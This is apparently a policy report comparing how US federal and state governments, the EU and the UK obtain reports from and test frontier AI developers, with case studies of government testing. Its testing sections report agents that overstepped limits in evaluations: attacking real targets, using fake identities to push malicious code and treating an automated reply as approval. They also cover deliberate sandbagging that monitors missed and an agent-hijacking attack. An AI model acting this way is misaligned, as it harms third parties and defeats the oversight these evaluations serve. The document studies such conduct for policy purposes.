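Each violation could cost $1 million a day. The private verifier, rather than a government tester, would see the model and the company most closely. It would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary, who could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A first order could last 45 days. The Secretary would have to state the order's basis and defend it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Anthropic received no comparable explanation in June.

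The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Under Secretary raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models could fall below the computing threshold, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

The bill may still change. Trahan was reworking it in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would expand incident reporting, require disclosure about AI systems that help build their successors and override only the weaker state laws. She published an outline on 19 November but had not released bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

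The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began in a test, with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it.

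The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, comes closest to the pre-release review that Order 14409 leaves optional. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The review would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

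Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft Anthropic has circulated that would require large developers to report major incidents to the Commerce Department and accept regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The reporting duties resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but the limits on government action are tighter. That is unsurprising, since Anthropic lost two models because of a letter from Commerce.

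Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but says that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### California, New York and Illinois

The only American laws written specifically to make frontier developers report are state laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators.

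SB 53 requires large developers to send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries go only to the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Officials can learn about models that the public may not know about, but only through the company's summary, and SB 53 gives the state no right to test a model.

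A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under SB 53 as signed, the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under that definition, a company could lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service and have no duty to tell California. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no such condition.

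Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. Incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. Violations include materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

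New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's model but sets a shorter deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. Developers must report them within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline helps a government that may still need to contain the damage, but developers will know less about the incident when they file.

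Illinois' SB 315 will add annual audits from 2028. An audit can show whether a company followed its published policy, which no one can tell from the policy alone. In its 2025 form, California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Another California bill, SB 813, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify models. A public register of auditors would help a government judge an audit report, but would not by itself give officials a right to see the evidence behind it.

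### The European Union

The European Commission has the broadest formal powers of the governments compared here. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to use them, through the AI Office, against providers of general-purpose models. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

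Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. The AI Office sent developers requests about security in August. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets the Commission order changes, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

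A provider that refuses access, ignores a request or gives misleading answers faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the fine could reach $600 million, far more than a single violation could cost it in California.

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories send the AI Office a safety and security report on each model with systemic risk by the time they put it on the EU market. Some may file an interim report and complete it within 15 business days. The report explains how the company assessed the risks and why it considers them acceptable. The Code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity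 breach, including the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign is still bound by the Act, but must use other means to show the AI Office that it complies.

The EU AI Act applies mainly to models on the EU market and largely exempts research and development before that point. A US company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months with little duty to tell the AI Office what it had learnt. California's power to require quarterly summaries is much smaller, but it directly covers this period of internal use.

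### The United Kingdom

Britain has no frontier AI statute, so AISI tests models only when developers let it. Levi and colleagues still consider the British government's role more institutionalised than under the American framework. An experienced testing body with good relationships with developers may see more than a regulator that has never used its powers. But a developer can decline a request, or offer a narrower test, without breaking any law on frontier AI.

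Other British laws still apply, including data protection law. Data protection authorities there and in the EU may expect a company to consult them when a model poses a high risk to individuals' data. Consultation could reveal a good deal about how the company handles personal information, but very little about whether its model can hack into a power station.

### The developers' objections

Developers worry first about trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service says that companies taking part in the American framework may face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-team results. Order 14409 calls for confidentiality and protection of intellectual property, but Ropes & Gray noted in June that the details remained to be negotiated. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer would need a separate agreement to have a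 remedy for a breach.

Officials can receive information without publishing it, which addresses the concern that competitors will read it. California's redaction rules and public records exemption work this way, and the EU's AI Act binds officials to confidentiality. But this also leaves independent researchers unable to check what a company told the government.

Governments can be hacked even when confidentiality rules protect the information they hold. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and cyber threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. Ropes & Gray adds that litigants might subpoena the data companies share with the government on software flaws, and that a foreign developer could face trouble at home for submitting a model to an American intelligence agency. Officials can reduce the risk by testing a model on the developer's systems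 without taking a copy of the weights, but they would still hold the results, which for a cyber test may include working attacks.

In the case of GPT-5.6, OpenAI complained mainly about delay, because defenders cannot use a model while the government reviews it. This is a real drawback, though in this case the public waited 13 days from the start of the preview. A fixed deadline limits the delay. The American AI Security Act goes further and lets a developer proceed if the government is late. This protects companies from an idle regulator, but it would also let a dangerous model through if the reviewers were short of staff.

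The last objection is that several governments ask for the same information. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a "patchwork" of rules. From January, one serious incident could require separate reports to California, New York and the AI Office, under different definitions and deadlines. A common form would eliminate much of this work while keeping every reporting duty. SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that it finds equivalent.

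Overriding the state laws would go much further, and the case for it depends on what replaces them. The bill as introduced would bar new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, while Trahan's revision would let states demand more. Overriding the state laws before Congress passes a replacement would leave American officials with fewer reports than they get now.

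The table compares the main arrangements. In the United States, officials can test a model only with the developer's consent, and the states that can require reports have no right to test.

| Arrangement | What the government can get, and when | Maximum penalty | May it test the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Order 14110 (2023 to January 2025) | Training activities, protection of weights and red-team results; quarterly under a rule that Commerce never adopted | $10,000 or a year in prison, or both, under the Defense Production Act | No express right; it received the developer's results |
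| US, Order 14409 | Access for up to 30 days before trusted partners, if the developer agrees | None | Yes, by agreement |
| US export control law | Records, testimony and licence applications | $1 million and 20 years in prison for a wilful violation | No general right |
| California, SB 53 | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | $1 million per violation | No |
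| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU, AI Act | Notification within two weeks; serious incident reports without undue delay; documents on request; from Code signatories, a safety report on each model with systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk |
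| UK | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | None specific to frontier AI | Yes, by agreement |

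## What do government testers get to see?

Government testers in the United States and Britain see what developers agree to show them, which is often much more than customers get. Developers have given both the American testing body, CAISI, and its British counterpart, AISI, access to models before release and to versions with some safeguards switched off. But few of the terms of this access are public. An official who reads a test result may not be able to tell whether the testers looked for a danger and found none, or had no means of looking.

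### How a government test works

Developers in both countries agree to testing voluntarily, then supply a version of the model. Before release, this may be a snapshot, which is a copy saved while the company is still adjusting the model. AISI examined a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. The released model may behave differently, so testers ideally check it as well. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, to learn about the system's design, and later attacked the released version.

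The two sides also have to agree on what kind of access testers get and for how long. Order 14409 provides for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive a covered model, but a developer can offer less. AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express. The publication date does not show how long AISI had been testing. Some attacks need little time. AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, but an agent may need days to break into a well-defended network.

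Question sets are the simplest tests to run. DualChem, which Scale AI developed with CAISI, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Red-teaming can take far more attempts. The New York Times watched AISI's team send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it explained how to make anthrax. To test agents, testers often use a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that the agent has to break into.

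The testers then tell the developer what they found. CAISI discovered two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but at first thought that the product's other protections would stop attackers from using them. It later combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. This free expert help is one reason for a developer to cooperate.

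Other officials may not see the same results. AISI publishes its research and works with Britain's security agencies. CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments by August 2026, and its staff now report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials whom the Associated Press interviewed for ABC News. Even Commerce may not have heard from CAISI before restricting Anthropic's models in June.

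### Levels of access

Researchers call access *black-box* when a tester can question a model and read its answers but cannot see how it produces them. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues wrote that audits of the leading models had relied mainly on this kind of access. They argued that auditors also need *white-box* access, to a model's inner workings, and *outside-the-box* access, to information such as training methods and the company's own test results. Governments have since obtained more than plain questions and answers, but seldom everything in the table below.

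| What testers get | What they can do with it | Risk questions it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Send prompts and read replies, as a customer would | Does the product give dangerous help? How hard is it to get past the safeguards? |
| Safeguards reduced or removed | Run tests that the filters or refusals would otherwise stop | What could the model do for someone who had got past its safeguards? |
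| Visible reasoning | Read the working that a model writes before it replies or acts | Did it recognise a limit before breaking it? Did it suspect a test? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on their own examples | Does it have abilities that ordinary tests miss? Could a user train its safeguards away? |
| Weights | Study the calculations inside the model and search for attacks more efficiently | Are there signs of hidden behaviour that its replies do not show? |
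| Internal documents | Read training records, test results and incident logs | How did the company reach its own conclusions? How does it use the model internally? |

Black-box testers learn little about a model's ability from a refusal, because a model that declines to explain a chemical synthesis may be able to explain it perfectly or not at all. Scale tested roughly 30 models on DualChem. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could have a harmful use. These results are useful evidence of how models respond to people who ask them directly. To find out what a model could do for someone who had defeated its safeguards, testers need a version without safeguards. They must still test the ordinary version separately.

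Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but developers often show customers only a summary. The full text can reveal that a model identified a rule and then broke it, which its actions alone might not show. But models do not always write down everything that affects what they do, so reasoning that shows no sign of misconduct is only weak evidence that there was none.

Fine-tuning is most useful when testers suspect sandbagging. In AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and another team could not reliably identify them. Further training on one correct example consistently restored the models' full performance. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. Fine-tuning can also test how durable a safeguard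 is. AISI reported in October 2026 that leaving dangerous material out of a biological model's training data was an effective safeguard but might not survive fine-tuning.

Developers have good reason to be careful with model weights, but testers can study them on the developer's own systems. Internal documents are less dangerous to share and can reveal things that no test of the model can, such as whether employees use it with the filters off. In July 2026, AISI published early lessons from attacking the internal monitoring systems of frontier AI companies, which means at least some developers have let government testers examine how they monitor their own models.

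### What CAISI's agreements cover

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. They covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements allow tests before release, further assessments after it and related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

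They also allow testing in classified settings. Government experts can then ask questions based on secret knowledge of weapons or foreign hackers without revealing it to everyone at the company. It is unclear whether such testing requires a developer to put its weights on a government computer.

CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May, but that total is a poor guide to how much it had learnt. Only some of the models it tested were unreleased, and a short set of questions adds as much to such a total as a month of red-teaming.

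CAISI has not published the full agreements, so outsiders do not know how many days it gets with each model, whether it can fine-tune a model or read its full reasoning, or whether a company must tell CAISI about changes made after the test. They also do not know what happens if a company stops supplying models. Knowing the number of days would help people judge CAISI's results and would not help an attacker, unlike some other details, such as which government network is running an unreleased model.

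### AISI's July test and the live internet

British testing shows more clearly what access can achieve, because AISI has published its methods and mistakes. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times across seven frontier models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. It gave the agents live internet access so that they could find tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, to measure the models' underlying ability.

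The instructions identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. But they did not spell out how the agents were allowed to use the internet. OpenAI says AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause of what followed.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the range. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI stressed the actions came from "a few connected behaviors", so they were not independent cases.

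In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, using fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code. In another case, an agent left account credentials online, and agents in later runs found and used them. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI knows of no real-world harm.

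AISI had removed the filters to measure the models' ability, but it also learnt how the models behaved without them. Testers using the public products might have missed this. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that neither model was commercially available in the configuration AISI used. The results therefore do not show how often a customer's agent would behave this way.

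The task may have encouraged the behaviour. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (tricking people into helping an attack), and the nearly impossible challenge may have pushed them towards unusual solutions. AISI also found mixed evidence on whether the agent understood that its targets were real. An agent that thought its targets were part of the exercise would still be dangerous, but would need a different remedy from one that knew it was deceiving a real person. In October, AISI (2026) published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 had ignored its limits, and Anthropic carried out its own.

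The incident also exposed a weakness at AISI, which had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran. A government that demands deeper access to dangerous models takes on responsibility for containing them. AISI now says that evaluators should grant internet access only where a test needs it, block out-of-scope actions in real time and design tests assuming that a capable model may overstep its instructions.

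### GPT-6 Astra before release

AISI ran its next major test of this behaviour entirely in simulation, drawing on earlier incidents. OpenAI gave AISI GPT-6 Astra before the public release, and AISI again switched off the cyber filters. It then measured how often the model carried out a *supply chain attack* (tampering with software that other people rely on) against a target outside the task's scope.

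GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, but the figure for GPT-6 Astra was 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra's methods included deceiving developers with fake identities and posting comments that disputed accurate security reviews. AISI then tightened the instructions to allow attacks only on a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so unclear instructions cannot explain all of the behaviour.

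GPT-6 Astra often sent requests for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI could discover this only because it could read the reasoning. To someone who saw only its actions, the model might have appeared to believe that a person had approved the attack.

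According to AISI, the test's main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. If GPT-6 Astra recognises simulations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and takes more risks in them, part of the increase from 6.3% to 29.2% may not appear in real use. AISI still thought the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block them, but this test did not measure how well they would.

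AISI published the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. It is not clear when OpenAI or the British and American governments first saw the result, so the published record does not show whether the test influenced the release.

### Why time matters

In December, AISI published a result that depended on long tests as well as access. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no attack route planted in advance, and gave the AI agents a single instruction, to take control of the network's research systems. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

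| Model | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |

If AISI had stopped each run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least half the time, and officials could have concluded that the model was much less capable than it is. In other research, AISI found that raising the compute limit changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast frontier AI appears to advance.

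The test was easier than a real break-in. AISI had again disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no security staff responding to alarms, and some Windows protections were off for technical reasons. A faulty router setting also let the models reach internal services more easily than AISI had intended. But the models could have done better with better tools, a larger budget or human help. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

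### Money and staff

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the annual budget of Britain's AISI, according to ABC News. Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report, puts AISI's budget at about £66 million. AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Comparing the two budgets leaves out the NSA and other American agencies, which also have relevant experts and information.

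Computing was a small expense in the Zero Energy runs. To build the network, AISI needed expertise, which is scarcer. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. A testing body with one-eighth of the money can still run standard question sets on many models, but it will find it much harder to build new tests like this whenever models become too capable for the old ones.

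CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lost the director's job after four days in spring 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director since. Other staff have left too. Voluntary testing depends heavily on people whom developers trust with unreleased models, so CAISI could lose access to those models because of these departures, even if every agreement stays in force.

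Some critics told the Associated Press that CAISI's closer link to the White House might lead officials to alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the link could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A finding is more likely to affect a decision if it reaches the White House, but officials there may also have more reason to want a particular answer.

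### Who tests first?

The American and British governments agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year, their testers worked together to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. It cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

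The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the administration official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release, which could be consistent with that policy if American agencies had tested the model first.

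AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier in September that Anthropic had not given AISI its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to some US organisations. Mint treated this as apparent compliance with the White House request, but the company may have had other reasons to limit early access to US organisations.

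An American review could give US agencies time to repair their networks before anyone abroad learns what a new model can do. It could also leave British testers too little time to influence the model's safeguards before release. That would hurt American users too, because they rely on the same safeguards that AISI helps developers strengthen. If CAISI carried out the review, it would control when AISI, the larger of the two testing bodies, could start.

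The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report from 11 October that developers could again give AISI early access. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name them all.

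Accounts of the reversal disagree on whether the earlier rule was binding. The Straits Times describes a request to developers, while NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes a policy that required White House approval. A request from Washington seems to have been enough to put British access in doubt for several weeks. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the new arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI's December results on GPT-6.2 Astra show that AISI still had access to OpenAI's newer models, but whether it has ever received Mythos 5.1 is not public.

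## What do developers leave out of their reports, or report late?

Most officials never test a frontier model themselves. They depend on what its developer publishes, mainly the system card. Recent cards are long and often describe a model's faults frankly. But they usually appear at release, when the developer's staff may have been using the model for weeks or months. They also often leave unclear what result would have led the company to decide differently.

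Developers can leave details of their tests unpublished until the day they release a model. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in its safety framework, and said it would publish more about its tests in the system card at launch. It published the card two days later, on the day it began releasing the model. Governments may have seen the evidence earlier, but anyone who relied on the card had no time to examine it before the launch.

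### OpenAI's tests for new biological threats

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "High" for biology and chemistry but not "Critical". OpenAI defines a High model as one that can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without a human.

OpenAI decided that Astra was not Critical after four tests of biological prediction. It set a score for each test that would suggest Critical ability, and no version of Astra reached any of those scores.

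| What the model had to predict | Score suggesting Critical ability | Best score by a version of Astra |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How small changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well three bat coronaviruses enter cells with receptors from 35 mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as bacterial viruses and plasmids (small rings of DNA) evolve together | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

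OpenAI describes the tests in some detail. It says that in the first, Astra received 5,000 labelled examples and had to score 1,100 others. The other three tests use unpublished laboratory data, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers, but outsiders cannot repeat those three.

OpenAI had human scores to compare with Astra's at the High level, but it gives none for the four tests at the higher, Critical level. On one set of virology questions used for the High level, 36 experts averaged 22.1% and Astra scored about 56%. OpenAI based the thresholds for the three newer Critical tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls those thresholds preliminary and expects to change them. Without human scores, readers can't tell whether a good virologist would score 0.3 or 0.9 on the coronavirus test, where Astra fell well short of 0.75.

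OpenAI also tested a version of Astra that it had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. OpenAI lists the software the model could use, but its descriptions of the tests omit the number of attempts and the hours allowed. It treats all the results as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

A low score could also be deliberate. In a separate experiment, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberately poor answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that held back in the biology tests, though the experiment doesn't show that Astra did.

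OpenAI set a threshold for each of the four tests, but did not say whether crossing just one would have been enough to change the rating. At an OpenAI workshop for 25 scientists and biosecurity experts, participants helped the company identify five bottlenecks for an expert seeking a new weapon: coming up with ideas, designing the biology, working in the laboratory, planning the operation and automating the laboratory. All four tests address only the design bottleneck, so a model could fail them all and still give dangerous help with another.

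OpenAI did publish outside results that cast some doubt on its conclusion. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that two versions of Astra were the first models it had tested to produce usable protein designs within its limits on time and computing. One of them also gave the first answer to earn full marks on a test of evading biological screening, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the approach would be efficient or reliable in practice.

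OpenAI does not publish its full case for its safeguards. It designed them around three detailed attack scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and shared the scenarios with selected outside reviewers but not the public. Its leaders also relied on a longer internal report about the safeguards, while the public received a summary.

OpenAI made three changes to Astra's card after the launch, which an official who read it only on launch day would have missed. On 9 September, it added that seeing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. It also removed a chart comparing models because readers might find it confusing. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the tests wrongly.

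### Anthropic's judgement on the same risk

Anthropic similarly distinguishes "CB-1", the ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons, from "CB-2", the ability to help make new ones. It has placed each of its recent models below CB-2. In June it called that judgement "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, said that the new model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

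The next judgement came in November, with Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the evidence at length. Anthropic had given expert teams 16 hours to work with the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders had so far given none of the teams' reports more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Other figures from the trial are less reassuring. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 days is more than seven times the 16 hours the teams had with the model. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without it.

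These are opinions and estimates, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with similar teams that worked without the model. People may overrate a tool that has just helped them. But the teams also reported problems with the software and tools around the model, and they might have produced better work without those problems.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 stays below the CB-2 threshold, but asks what number would have put it above that threshold. Anthropic has moved away from setting such numbers in advance. According to a summary in hugobowne's *Section 2*, the policy it adopted in February puts less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Its models now reach the top of the scale on many of the older tests, which leaves more to judgement.

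This approach lets Anthropic consider faults that a quiz would miss. In the November trial, the model cited research that was only superficially related to the problem and overestimated how new its ideas were. But an official can't tell whether a feasibility score of 5 or 8 would have worried Anthropic. OpenAI's thresholds at least let outsiders see how close a model came to crossing them, although the company can still revise them before the next model.

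### How developers score against each other

In April, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) stated as fact that AI companies were "growing less transparent as models grow more powerful". *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) offers qualified support for this. It scored developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, from training data to use after release. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

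Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. The index also covers many subjects that have little to do with dangerous capabilities, so a high score would not show that a company had tested properly for weapons risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* focuses more directly on safety, and outside experts grade companies on their practices. No company received more than a C+ overall in 2025.

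A reporting standard called STREAM comes closer to what an official reading a system card needs. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it with advice from 23 experts, and started with chemical and biological tests. They ask developers to explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decision. OpenAI explains well what its four tests measure and how it ran them. Both companies are weaker on how the results affected their decisions, since neither says exactly how worse results would have led to a different one.

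### Models that only the company uses

A developer can start using a model internally as soon as training ends, but customers wait weeks while staff teach it to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it on important tasks. *Under the Radar*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 developers' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. The wait can be longer, as when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later.

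Anthropic gave staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to hugobowne's *Section 1*, a summary of the model's system card. Before that, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's internal systems, its first such check before an internal deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated 7 April, 42 days after staff got the early version.

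Order 14409 did not exist then, but its 30-day access period, counted back from 7 April, would have begun on 8 March, after staff had been using the model for 12 days. If the gap between first internal use and release were four months, government testers could arrive three months after that first use. If the company never planned to release the model, there would be no release date from which to count the period.

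Under the order, developers and officials would also discuss whether models "under development" meet the threshold. The America First Policy Institute says it is unclear whether those talks would lead to any access or testing, or at what stage. The institute found a similar gap in the June export controls, which named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but no successor. Some reports suggest that Anthropic finished training a successor later that month. The US government also has no view into Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by one of OpenAI's founders, because the company has never released a model.

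Internal models matter partly because companies use them to build the next ones. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, argued that this gives companies a growing reason to keep their best research tools from competitors. If they are right, the gap between internal and public models will widen as the internal ones become more important.

A report on a released model can therefore be out of date on the question that concerns officials most, which is how much AI is speeding up AI research. In September, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show that AI had doubled the pace of its development work for a sustained period. In November, it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic could not say this with confidence, because METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had estimated days earlier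 that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3.

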